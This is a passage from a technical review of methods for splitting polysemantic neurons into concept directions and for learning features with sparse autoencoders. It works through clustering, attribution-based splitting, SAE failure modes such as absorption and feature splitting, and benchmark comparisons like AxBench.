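O'Mahony and colleagues use Ward linkage, which always chooses the merge that adds least to the spread within clusters. Merging clusters $A$ and $B$, with means $m_A$ and $m_B$, increases the total squared distance between the images and their cluster means by

$$\frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|} \, \lVert m_A - m_B \rVert^2$$

The threshold applies to a distance based on this cost. Raising the threshold produces fewer, broader clusters.

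Neuron 1 in O'Mahony and colleagues' experiments responds to underwater photographs. At thresholds between about 14 and 17, its top images form two clusters, one of general underwater scenes such as coral and one of scuba divers. Above 17, they form a single cluster. O'Mahony and colleagues present this dependence on the threshold as an advantage, because users can choose how finely to divide concepts. They also suggest that concepts may be better understood as varying continuously than as a fixed set of separate items.

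Neuron 35, which responds to apples and to sports photographs, has two clusters at every threshold from about 16 to 28. A division that persists across such a wide range is better evidence of two meanings than one that disappears at a threshold of 17.

The formula also shows why rare meanings are easy to lose. Merging two clusters of 20 images increases the within-cluster sum of squares by 10 times the squared distance between their means, but merging a cluster of 3 with one of 40 increases it by only 2.8 times the squared distance. A small group is therefore more likely to be merged into a larger one, and if it stays separate, the five-image rule removes it. Doubling the number of images in every group also doubles the increase from each merge, so a threshold tuned for 100 images may leave more clusters when applied to 200. The number of clusters therefore depends partly on the analyst's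 choices.

### Results in Inception-v3

O'Mahony and colleagues tested the method on Inception-v3, using 130 random images from each ImageNet category to reduce computation. They mostly studied Mixed 7b, a layer near the end of the network with 2,048 neurons, and set the threshold to 15.

At this threshold, the top images for neuron 35 formed three clusters: apples, sports, and a group of three images dominated by a net-like pattern. The last cluster was too small to keep, which left two concept vectors. The method also found two vectors for neuron 5, which responds to peacocks and vans. Neuron 27 responds to toilet rolls and the faces of one breed of dog. Neuron 16 responds to elliptical shapes in many kinds of object, and its images formed a single cluster, as one would hope for a monosemantic neuron. Most of the neurons the researchers analysed in this layer were polysemantic to some degree.

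The researchers checked the vectors for neuron 35 by finding the images with the largest projections onto each one. The images for the first vector showed apples, and those for the second showed sports. Feature visualisation produced nothing recognisable for the neuron itself. It produced round shapes with a hollow for a stem for the first vector, and large green areas like playing fields for the second. The second vector may therefore represent grass pitches more than sport.

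Eight people, including three domain experts, then judged concepts from the first eight neurons, a choice meant to prevent cherry-picking. In four questions, they had to find the image that did not belong with four others, and everyone answered all four correctly. In another four, they judged whether a given label suited a set of images, and they said it did 97 per cent of the time, or in 31 of 32 answers. The one objection came from an expert who wanted to replace "curvy" with "sinusoidal". In the last two questions, participants proposed their own labels.

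These results show that people recognise themes in the groups of images. However, the perfect score on the first task comes from only four questions. The odd image came from a different concept vector with the same starting point, such as the same neuron, and the two concepts can be as easy to tell apart as apples and a football match.

### Two groups of images that share a neuron

Suppose a layer has three neurons, and neuron 1 responds to both apples and sport. Its top apple images have the activation vector (5, 4, 0), and its top sports images have (5, 0, 4). Both vectors have length $\sqrt{41} \approx 6.4$, so the concept vectors are

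$$v_{\text{apple}} = (0.78, 0.62, 0) \qquad v_{\text{sport}} = (0.78, 0, 0.62)$$

Their cosine similarity is 25/41, or about 0.61. The two groups of images have little in common, but both vectors have a large neuron 1 component because the method selected the images for activating that neuron.

The mean of the two groups is (5, 2, 2). Subtracting it leaves (0, 2, −2) for apples and (0, −2, 2) for sport. Neuron 1 is now zero for both, so only neurons 2 and 3 distinguish the two meanings. The actual concept vectors for neuron 35 follow a similar pattern, with peaks at other neurons that appear in only one of the two vectors.

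Subtracting the mean separates the meanings more cleanly, but the resulting direction, (0, 0.71, −0.71), is a contrast between them, like a relative CAV. The table compares the readings for four images.

| Image | Activation vector | Neuron 1 | Apple vector | Sport vector | Contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple | (5, 4, 0) | 5 | 6.4 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Sport | (5, 0, 4) | 5 | 3.9 | 6.4 | −2.8 |
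| A third thing that excites neuron 1 | (5, 0, 0) | 5 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Something that excites only neuron 2 | (0, 4, 0) | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.8 |

The apple vector gives its highest reading for apples, but it also gives a reading of 3.9 for sport and for the unrelated third image. The contrast direction does not respond to the third image. However, it gives the same reading for an apple as for an image that does not activate neuron 1, so its reading no longer indicates whether the neuron the analyst wanted to explain is active.

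If the baseline is instead the average of ordinary images, say (1, 1, 1), subtracting it leaves (4, 3, −1) and (4, −1, 3), which have a cosine similarity of 0.38. Each vector is the usual difference of means between a group and the rest of the dataset. Both still have a large component for neuron 1, because it is unusually active in both groups.

### Results that the method guarantees

O'Mahony and colleagues report that the images in a cluster have much larger projections onto their concept vector than onto the neuron's own axis. The average projection has to be larger, because a cluster's average projection onto a direction $d$ of length 1 is $m_j \cdot d$, which is largest when $d$ is the concept vector, $m_j / \lVert m_j \rVert$. In the example, the apple images have a projection of 6.4 onto their concept vector and 5 onto neuron 1. A random handful of images would also have a larger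 average projection onto the vector computed from their own mean than onto the neuron's axis.

They also report that images in different clusters are further apart than images in the same cluster, which is what clustering is designed to achieve. The comparison for neuron 35 covers only the 52 images left after the method removed the rest, so the two vectors don't describe nearly half of the neuron's top images.

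The search for the highest projections was a fairer test, because any image in the dataset could have ranked first. But it examined only the top of the range, where the images used to compute the vector are more likely to appear. In a dataset of 130,000 images, the top 100 are fewer than one in a thousand, and a direction may respond more weakly to other things. O'Mahony and colleagues acknowledge that the clusters depend on the dataset.

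They also didn't test whether the network uses these directions. They could have measured how class scores change along the apple vector, as TCAV does, or removed the vector from the activations to see whether the network still recognised apples.

Another missing check is whether a neuron's top images fall into groups more clearly than they would by chance. Gupta and Kumar (2025) try to provide this check in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*. They crop the 50 image patches that most activate a neuron and represent them with CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with captions. Their index multiplies three scores: how well separated the groups are, how well they match the dataset's categories, and how clearly each group matches one text description. They calibrate each score against a version of the data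 without meaningful structure.

The calibration of the first score does not work as described. Gupta and Kumar try to destroy any cluster structure by rotating the set of CLIP vectors at random. But a rotation leaves every distance unchanged, and the score depends only on distances, so the rotated data has the same clusters as the original. The other two scores don't have this problem. In a ResNet-50, the index was much higher in the last block of layers than in the one before. This may partly reflect the second score, since later layers usually represent object categories more clearly.

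Gupta and Kumar also pasted patches into other images. Patches that matched one of a neuron's clusters raised its activation more than control patches did. This confirms that the patches activate the neuron, but again doesn't show what the rest of the network does with the signal.

### Clustering by what drove the neuron

An activation vector describes everything in an image, including things unrelated to the chosen neuron. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) therefore cluster images by what caused the neuron to activate. They assume that each meaning reaches the neuron through a different circuit, a set of connected neurons in earlier layers. In their main example, one neuron responds to both hairy dogs and mazes.

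For each of the neuron's top 100 images, PURE computes how much every neuron $i$ in the previous layer contributed to its activation $A$:

$$R_i = a_i \, \frac{\partial A}{\partial a_i}$$

This is the activation $a_i$ multiplied by its weight $w_i$ when the neuron applies a ReLU to a weighted sum and that sum is positive. Suppose the previous layer has neurons for fur, straight lines and grass, and the dog-and-maze neuron gives them weights of 1, 1 and 0.

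| Image | Activations in the previous layer | Contributions to the neuron |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A dog on grass | (4, 0, 6) | (4, 0, 0) |
| A dog indoors | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) |
| A maze on grass | (0, 4, 6) | (0, 4, 0) |

The dog on grass is closer in activations to the maze on grass (a distance of 5.7) than to the other dog (6). When we compare contributions instead, the two dogs are identical and the maze is 5.7 away from both. The grass no longer affects the distances because it has no effect on the neuron. O'Mahony and colleagues use activations in the neuron's own layer, which can also include irrelevant background.

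PURE then applies k-means to the contributions. Each cluster becomes a "virtual neuron", and PURE assigns a new image to the one with the nearest centre. O'Mahony and colleagues aim to find directions in the neuron's layer, but a virtual neuron isn't one. The neuron still produces one number, and PURE only labels which meaning was responsible for it, so an image with both a dog and a maze gets a single label.

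Dreyer and colleagues compared the two kinds of clustering on the second-to-last layer of three ResNet classifiers. They cropped each top image to the part that activated the neuron and used CLIP to measure how similar the crops were. For two to five clusters per neuron, crops were more similar within clusters and less similar between them when the clusters were based on contributions rather than activations. PURE did almost as well as clustering the crops directly with DINOv2, a large vision model that served as the ideal. Distances between contributions also matched CLIP's distances more closely than distances between activations did.

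The likely reason is that a neuron's top images can contain objects that change the activations without affecting the neuron's response. For example, the top images for one neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon sometimes also contain aeroplanes or boats.

The comparison tests the choice of what to cluster more than it tests O'Mahony and colleagues' complete method, because both methods were run using k-means with a fixed number of clusters, without the distance threshold or the removal of small clusters. Scoring cropped images also favours a method that ignores the background, although this seems right if the aim is to explain one neuron.

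Using CLIP to score the methods is a more serious limitation. One neuron appears to detect triangular shapes, which occur in toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP separates the windmills from the dogs, so a method that correctly kept them together would score worse. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests with people and in controlled settings. They also found neurons on which each method failed. When many of the top images came from one category, activation clustering sometimes put that category in one cluster and everything else in the other, and PURE made similar mistakes.

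Dreyer and colleagues also conclude that most neurons are rather monosemantic, whereas O'Mahony and colleagues found some polysemanticity in most of the neurons they analysed. In the ResNet-50, splitting produced a large improvement for only a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons. The two studies used different networks and different criteria, so their findings do not directly contradict each other.

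### Splitting the neuron inside the network

Researchers can also use contributions to rewire a network so that each meaning has its own neuron. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) did this for neurons that matter to two ImageNet categories. They averaged the contributions for each category and treated a neuron as polysemantic if its two averages had a cosine similarity below 0.5. For example, neuron 1660 in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers, and its two averages have a similarity of 0.47.

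They then make two copies of the neuron. From the clock copy they delete the input weights that matter mainly for cauliflowers, and from the cauliflower copy those that matter mainly for clocks. A third neuron subtracts what the copies have in common, so the network's output stays the same. Across all the neurons they split, the copy for the first category kept 114 per cent of the original activation on images of that category, while the other copy gave −9 per cent. On images of the second category, the first copy gave −21 per cent and the second 125 per cent. The method needs category labels, so it can't find meanings that don't correspond to categories.

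*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The method clusters the contributions without labels, then divides each of the neuron's input weights among several subunits. A weight goes to the subunits whose images depend on it clearly more than the other subunits' images do. If no subunits stand out, all of them share the weight equally. The divided weights always add up to the original, so the subunits sum exactly to the neuron's activation before any ReLU.

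In one run on DINOv2, the method split 673 of the layer's 768 neurons. The number of meanings it finds per neuron again depends on the settings. In other DINOv2 runs, lowering the minimum cluster size from 1,000 image patches to 750 raised the average number of subunits per neuron from 8 to 11.4.

Bağcı and colleagues also tested directions that closely resemble concept vectors, made from the centres of clustered activations. They scored each set of units on coherence and predictability, both as percentages, and ranked the sets. Coherence measures how similar a unit's top images are in the network's own activation space. Predictability measures how well a single concept predicts the unit's activation across new images, including weak activations. For the ranking, three vision-language models compared sets of top images and picked the ones with the clearer theme.

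| How the units were made | Coherence | Predictability | Rank by the models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random split of the weights | 35.7 | 13.4 | 4 |
| Clustered activations (density-based) | 80.1 | 25.7 | 3 |
| Clustered activations (k-means) | 78.6 | 27.3 | 5 |
| Clustered contributions (k-means) | 52.7 | 35.6 | 2 |
| Clustered contributions (density-based) | 64.9 | 34.1 | 1 |

Clustered activations are clearly best on coherence but clearly worse than clustered contributions on every other measure. With k-means, the models ranked them below a random split. Bağcı and colleagues expected the high coherence because the directions are averages in the same space that the score uses. O'Mahony and colleagues' measurements of distance and projection have the same weakness. Clustered activations predict better than random splits, so they capture something real, but much less than their coherence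 suggests.

A further experiment tested whether a model uses the subunits. The researchers asked LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images, whether a photograph contained an object, such as a cake. They found the subunits that pushed the answer towards "yes", set them to zero and asked for a new description. At the best setting, the object disappeared from 69 per cent of the descriptions, and 56 per cent of the other objects remained. Changing whole neurons removed the object from 55 per cent of the descriptions and kept 41 per cent of the other objects at best. The subunits therefore affect the model's output and allow more selective changes than neurons do, although the edited descriptions still lost many unrelated objects.

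### Neurons in language models

Contributions are as easy to compute for text as for images. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) applied the idea to every neuron in the MLP layers of GPT-2 small, which process each token (a word or piece of a word) separately. Foote multiplies each entry of the vector that enters the layer by the neuron's weight for that entry, and calls the result a neuron embedding. Foote then clusters texts whose embeddings point in similar directions.

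Foote kept the first 100 examples that reached at least 75 per cent of the neuron's maximum activation, rather than the 100 strongest, to catch meanings that activate the neuron slightly less. The examples for one neuron formed six clusters, two of which concerned numbers of events. Another neuron had a common meaning and a rare one, with almost 50 times as many examples of the common meaning. Someone reading a short list of examples would probably miss the rare meaning. O'Mahony and colleagues' method would also miss it, because only about two in 100 examples would have that meaning and the method drops clusters with fewer than five.

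Multiplying by the weights reduced the median distance within clusters from 0.31 to 0.21 and increased the distance between them from 0.63 to 0.73. However, the multiplication changes the space in which the distances are measured, so tighter clusters are not necessarily more accurate. Foote also notes that the method analyzes one neuron at a time, so it cannot find features that appear only when several neurons are considered together.

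Different meanings may also activate a neuron at different strengths. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) examined polysemantic neurons in GPT-2 and found that the activations for each concept usually followed a roughly bell-shaped distribution. For most of the neurons, the distributions had distinct averages and limited overlap, though for some they overlapped completely. If one meaning typically produces an activation of 8 and another an activation of 4, the 100 examples with the highest activations could all show the first meaning.

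*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) samples texts at several high percentiles of a neuron's activation. It groups them using a separate model of sentence meaning, and a language model describes each group. This gives several descriptions per neuron, but the groups reflect what the sentence model treats as similar, which may not be what the neuron responds to.

Bağcı and colleagues also applied their method to the small language model Gemma 3 270M. One neuron, which responded to both web-page styling and conversational prose, split into 24 subunits. The eight they examined included subunits for font settings, the Middle East and dates in error logs. Automatically generated descriptions predicted activations better for subunits than for whole neurons, scoring 75.9 against 62.1. In another test, a language model had to pick out which of five texts did not activate a unit. It scored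 20.8 for subunits and 20.3 for neurons, hardly better than the 20 expected from guessing. The score rose to 38.3 when only activations above 75 per cent of the maximum counted, so the subunits seem to have clear themes mainly when they are strongly active.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) splits the description of a neuron instead of its activations. GPT-4o reads texts that strongly activate the neuron, writes broad explanations of what they have in common, and breaks these into single conditions, such as "activates when the text contains a particular symbol". The method groups conditions with similar wording and picks one from each group. GPT-4o then rewrites each explanation up to five times, guided by a score for how well it predicts the neuron's activations on new texts. Another language model makes these predictions from the explanation, and the score is their correlation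 with the actual activations.

Liu and colleagues tested the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. They found about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and a little over two in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Rewriting improved the average score in every layer by 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.45 to 0.51 in layer 5 of the Llama model. The baseline was the same method without the rewriting step, so the gain shows that rewriting helps, but not whether splitting does. They also compared their method with an earlier one that gives one description per neuron, but they only showed example descriptions side by side, without scores.

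Some of those examples suggest that the count of meanings is too high. For one neuron, NeuronScope lists the town name "Rolla", towns known for particular institutions, and the names of populated places anywhere. These are one meaning at three levels of generality. For another, it gives six explanations that all concern computer code, two of which describe the start of a comment. The first draft for that neuron also included words for calculation, such as "compute", but the final list omits them.

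## Comparing concept directions with features learned by sparse autoencoders

Clustering a neuron's top images reveals only the features that strongly activate it. A feature represented weakly across hundreds of neurons might not appear in any neuron's top images. Other methods avoid this by learning directions for a whole layer at once, also without labels.

### From matrix factorisation to sparse autoencoders

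Matrix factorisation arranges the activation vectors in a table with one row per input and approximates this table as the product of two others. One contains a set of directions, and the other gives the amount of each direction in every input. Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses directions at right angles that account for as much of the variance as possible. It never finds more directions than there are neurons, so it cannot separate features in superposition. Non-negative matrix factorisation does not require right angles, but it allows no negative amounts. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, point out that it also requires solving an optimisation problem for each new input, whereas reading a direction takes only a dot product.

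A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained on the activation vectors of another network. Its encoder turns an activation vector $a$ into a longer list of feature activations $z$, and its decoder rebuilds $a$ from them:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W a + b), \qquad \hat{a} = c + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m$$

Each feature $i$ has a decoder direction $d_i$ of length 1, and there are usually several times as many features as neurons. Training minimises

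$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \, (z_1 + z_2 + \dots + z_m)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which keeps most features at zero for any one input.

SAE designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity, according to *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026). TopK SAEs keep only the $K$ largest activations for each input and set the rest to zero. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature and set activations below it to zero. Matryoshka SAEs learn nested sets of features, from small to large.

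We can build an SAE by hand for the two-neuron layer in which dogs lie along (1, 0), cars along (0.71, 0.71) and cats along (0, 1).

| Feature | Encoder | Decoder direction | A dog | A car | A cat | A dog and a cat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | ReLU($a_1 - a_2$) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | ReLU($2.41a_1 + 2.41a_2 - 2.41$) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.41 |
| Cat | ReLU($a_2 - a_1$) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

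The SAE rebuilds the first three photographs exactly, using one feature for each. PCA could not do this because it would find only two directions. The encoder weights for dogs, (1, −1), form a filter that cancels cars, while the decoder direction, (1, 0), is the pattern. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use this distinction to argue that the decoder directions better represent what an SAE has learned.

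In the last column, the SAE incorrectly represents a dog and a cat as a strong car. A better encoder would not necessarily fix this, because the loss is lower for the wrong representation. Both representations reconstruct (1, 1) exactly, but the sparsity penalty is 2 for a dog and a cat and only 1.41 for a car of strength 1.41.

### Three objectives, none of them single meaning

| Method | What the analyst supplies | What the method optimises |
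| --- | --- | --- |
| CAV from a classifier | Examples with and without a concept | Agreement with the labels |
| O'Mahony and colleagues' concept vectors | A neuron and a distance threshold | Similarity among the top images in each cluster |
| SAE | Unlabelled activations, the number of features and a sparsity setting | Accurate reconstruction from few active features |

A direction can do well on label agreement, cluster compactness or SAE loss and still respond to several things. If all the striped examples are red and none of the others are, a direction for "red or striped" can agree perfectly with the labels. A cluster can be compact because its images share a green background. An SAE can achieve a low loss with features that merge or split the concepts people would name.

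Features in superposition should be numerous, sparse and nearly at right angles, which is why SAEs are often presented as a direct route to monosemantic features. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that these three conditions are at most necessary, because a set of directions can satisfy all of them without matching anything a person would recognise. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that only the reconstruction term in the SAE's training objective is tied directly to the network under study. The sparsity penalty is an assumption about what features are like, and it causes several known faults of SAEs.

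### One concept spread over several features

An SAE may have separate features for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general. This is called feature splitting, and *Tree SAE* (2026) notes that it gets worse as SAEs grow. Each narrow feature may have a single meaning, but if the network uses a general punctuation feature, the SAE has failed to find it.

Splitting also makes it hard to check an SAE against human labels. Suppose an SAE has separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, which make up 50, 40 and 10 per cent of all punctuation marks. As a detector of punctuation, the comma feature has a precision of 1, because it fires only on commas, but a recall of 0.5, because it misses the other half of the marks. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.67, while the three features together would score 1.

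Klotz and colleagues match each labelled concept to a group of features. Their method picks the feature that best fits the label, sets aside the images on which it fires, and looks for the feature that best fits the remaining images. It repeats this until another feature would no longer improve the F1 score. In sparse autoencoders trained on the image models CLIP and DINOv2, groups consistently matched the labels better than single features did.

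This method counts a concept as present if any feature in the group fires, which works for punctuation but not for every concept that is split across features. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a "striped belly" split into one feature for stripes and one for bellies. That concept requires both features, and a group that fires for either would also respond to striped wings and plain bellies.

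A group of features can also match a label because of something that appears with the concept. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues made pairs of images that differ in a single attribute, such as a bird whose belly changes from plain to striped. Features matched to the new attribute should switch on, and those matched to the old one should switch off. Larger SAEs matched the labels better but tended to respond less well to these changes. The extra features apparently made it easier to fit the labels without representing the attributes. Klotz and colleagues recommend SAEs of moderate size.

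### General features with gaps

A more misleading fault is feature absorption, in which a general feature doesn't fire on some inputs it should cover because a narrower feature fires instead. In an example from *Tree SAE*, a feature for female names responds to "Mary" and "Jane" but not to "Lily", because "Lily" has its own feature.

Shi and colleagues present a proof by Chanin and others that absorption lowers the sparsity penalty without affecting the reconstruction. Suppose that every female name shifts the activations by $w_1$ and that "Lily" shifts them by a further $w_2$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are perpendicular and have length 1. The table compares two pairs of decoder directions.

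| Decoder directions | Activations for "Mary" | Activations for "Lily" | Penalty for "Lily" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $w_1$ and $w_2$ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| $w_1$ and $(w_1 + w_2)/\sqrt{2}$ | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both SAEs rebuild both names exactly, but the second has a lower penalty. This is also true if the penalty counts active features instead of adding up their activations, since the second SAE uses one feature for "Lily" and the first uses two. Better training would not remove the gap, because the SAE with the gap does better on the training objective.

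The top-activating examples for the general feature would all be female names, so it would look monosemantic. Someone would discover that it misses "Lily" only by checking names on which it should fire. This gap also matters for interventions, because removing the feature would not change the activations for "Lily". Shi and colleagues report average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in larger and sparser SAEs. These rates come from comparing SAE features with directions fitted to labelled examples, so measuring absorption in SAEs, which are trained without labels, requires something very like a CAV.

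The same arithmetic applies to concepts that often occur together. If redness and triangles shift the activations by one unit each at right angles, representing a red triangle incurs a sparsity penalty of 2 with separate features and 1.41 with a single "red triangle" feature. When most triangles are red, training therefore favors the combined feature. Klotz and colleagues call this feature composition. CAVs become entangled for a similar reason, but a researcher who suspects that a CAV is entangled can choose different counterexamples. An SAE's training dataset is usually far too large to balance in this way.

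### Concepts that form curves

The ideas of splitting, absorption and composition all depend on each concept having a direction for the SAE to find. But some concepts form curves or surfaces, such as the circle of weekdays in some language models. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) study how SAEs handle these shapes. They call the shapes manifolds, a word they describe as "partly convention" and "partly hope".

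They first looked for such shapes in layer 19 of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Weekdays, colours, temperatures and ages all formed smooth structures in which neighbouring points had similar meanings. When they moved the activations gradually from the average for one weekday to the average for the next, the probabilities of the model's answers also changed smoothly. The shapes therefore affect the model's output.

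An SAE could represent a circle in two ways. Since a circle lies in a plane, a few features could act as coordinates, for example four features pointing up, down, left and right, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture. Or each feature could cover one stretch of the circle, which they call tiling. The sparsity penalty favours tiling if the SAE has enough features. For example, if the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the first day after the rightmost point has coordinates of 0.62 and 0.78. Representing that day by coordinates takes two active features and gives a penalty of 1.41, while a single feature pointing straight at it gives a penalty of 1.

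Seven weekday features might each look monosemantic, but examining any one of them alone would not reveal that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that researchers have to interpret the features as a group.

Real SAEs were less tidy than either option. The researchers trained five designs on 500 million tokens and kept those that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. These SAEs needed many more features to rebuild a concept's shape than the shape has dimensions, and many of the features overlapped, which the researchers call dilution. When the concept was calendar years, most SAEs learned some features for the final digit, which activated on years a decade apart, and others with information about the decade. Someone who saw only 1977, 1987 and 1997 among a feature's top examples might struggle to say what they had in common.

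In a test on 48 artificial shapes in a 128-dimensional space, sparse autoencoders captured the shapes best when about four features were active for each input. Unrelated shapes shared features when fewer were active, and redundant features became active when the number was higher.

Bhalla and colleagues also tried to recover the groups from trained SAEs by fitting a statistical model. It estimates whether each pair of features tends to fire together or exclude each other, adjusting for how often each fires and for the other features. The model correctly grouped the features for colours, days and temperatures, as did a simpler measure of how often features fire together. Comparing decoder directions by cosine similarity failed to do so, because features that cover different parts of one shape can point in very different directions. The statistical model also found an unexpected shape, related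 to the degree of measurement error in scientific texts. Still, the researchers call such grouping a workaround, because features that respond to a mixture of things make the statistics less clear.

They suggest that curved concepts explain several earlier disappointing results with SAEs. Two SAEs trained on the same data may learn different features because there are many equally good ways to cover one curve with features. Moving the activations along a single feature may work poorly because it pushes them off the curve. These explanations are plausible, but absorption and composition would also make single features unreliable, and the experiments do not show how much each contributes.

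### Learning separate directions for reading and writing

An SAE's encoder provides a direction for reading each feature, and its decoder provides another for writing it. Doumanoglou and colleagues learn such pairs for image classifiers without reconstructing the activations. They object that a method based on reconstruction must account for everything in a layer, including noise unrelated to any concept, and that SAEs still leave part of the activations unexplained.

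Their method combines three elements:

- It learns the reading directions by grouping the activation vectors of image patches according to where they point. Each direction has a threshold, so it gives a nearly yes-or-no answer for every patch, and training encourages few yeses per patch.
- It estimates a writing direction for each concept statistically, extending an earlier formula for a single concept to several at once.
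- It adjusts the directions so that the patches on which the concept detectors are undecided coincide with the activations for which the network is undecided between its own predictions.

The last element uses the later layers of the network, which none of the three objectives in the table above does. It should favour concepts that influence the output over those merely present. On artificial data with known answers, the method recovered the true pairs when earlier methods failed. On four families of image networks, its reading directions often scored substantially better on interpretability measures than those of other unlabelled methods. Doumanoglou and colleagues had earlier used the network's predictions in a different way, and the new approach improved these measures by up to 22.56 per cent in three of four cases.

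The objective still does not require a direction to have a single meaning. For example, one that mixes aeroplanes with sky could divide inputs clearly into two groups and influence the network's predictions.

### Combining labels with sparse autoencoders

Since SAEs separate features without knowing which concepts matter and CAVs start from a concept but may mix it with others, several groups have tried to combine them. The simplest way is to fit the CAV to the SAE's feature activations instead of the original ones. The decoder then converts the resulting weights $w$ into a direction in the original activation space:

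$$v \propto w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + \dots + w_m d_m$$

*Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (Labroo, Qian and Knill, 2026) uses these vectors to test whether two systems that grade spoken English give grades that depend on things like a speaker's first language. One system, based on the language model BERT, takes a transcript as input. The other, based on the speech model Whisper, also processes the recording.

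Concepts became easier to detect in the SAE's features. Several CAVs trained on the original activations had assigned every speaker to one group, but none did so in SAE space. However, the converted directions had less effect on the grade. In a layer of the BERT system with only 20 neurons, the average cosine similarity between the CAV for Dutch speakers and the gradient of the grade was 0.48. With the SAE it fell to 0.08, which would suggest that the grade hardly depends on whether the speaker is Dutch. In a Whisper layer with 2,048 neurons, the similarity was 0.04 with or without the SAE.

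Labroo and colleagues conclude that the SAE did not improve the measurement of bias. An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations, which does not require it to preserve the particular directions that affect the grade. The higher figure isn't proof of unfairness, since Dutch speakers in the training data scored 0.82 points above the others on a six-point scale.

An SAE can also remove noise from the activation vectors used to fit a CAV. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) find the SAE features that best separate examples with and without a concept, multiply those features' activations by 10 to 100, and rebuild the activation vectors. They then compute a concept direction from the rebuilt vectors and add it to a model's activations to steer its behaviour.

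The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The success rate is the rise in the percentage of answers that show the desired behaviour.

| Concept | Classifier | Classifier with SAE | Difference of means | Difference of means with SAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flattering the user | 10 | 22 | 18 | 24 |
| Accepting correction | 6 | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Preferring short-term rewards | 14 | 18 | 12 | 18 |
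| Amazon reviews | 18 | 22 | 38 | 44 |
| Political speech | 12 | 22 | 20 | 36 |
| Twitter sentiment | −2 | 8 | −2 | 2 |

The SAE improved steering in all twelve comparisons, by 2 to 16 points (the paper's abstract gives the range as 4 to 16). But with 50 prompts per concept, a 2-point gain is just one more successful answer. Some of the gain may also come from extra tuning, because Zhao and colleagues tried seven values for the number of features to amplify and five for the amplification factor, and the ordinary methods have neither setting. When they amplified the other features instead, steering usually got worse, which supports their view that the SAE separates the concept from noise.

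*AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses concept labels to train the SAE itself. It first trains an SAE in the usual way, then continues training with extra terms in the loss. One term assigns each labelled concept to a reserved feature. Another discourages the remaining features from carrying the same information, and a third requires the reserved features to be sufficient for predicting the answer.

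Yang and colleagues tested their method on GPT-2 with questions about 1,000 invented people, covering six relations such as birth city and university. When they switched off the feature for one relation and switched on the feature for another, the model answered a different question about the same person, as intended, in 94.8 per cent of cases. They also measured how much more the most informative feature reveals about a relation than the second most informative. For an ordinary SAE this gap was 0.000 for all six relations, so no single feature stood out for any of them.

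This degree of control is impressive, but it was shown only for six relations in a small model trained on artificial biographies. The method also loses the main attraction of SAEs, their ability to reveal concepts nobody thought to label. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the one-to-one match comes from their training and may not reflect how the model itself organises the information.

### AxBench

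*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct comparison for language models. It covers two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts come from automatically written descriptions of features in GemmaScope, a public collection of SAEs. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that include it, and the researchers paired these with ordinary answers from the Gemma models. Methods that need labels had 144 training examples per concept.

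In the detection test, a method had to recognise the concept in new texts, including difficult ones that use a related word in another sense. The score is the AUC, the probability that the method gives a higher reading to a random text with the concept than to a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

In the steering test, each method pushed the model towards the concept while it answered unrelated instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. The averages over the four layers were as follows.

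| Method | Detection | Steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking the model in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (training a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
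| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

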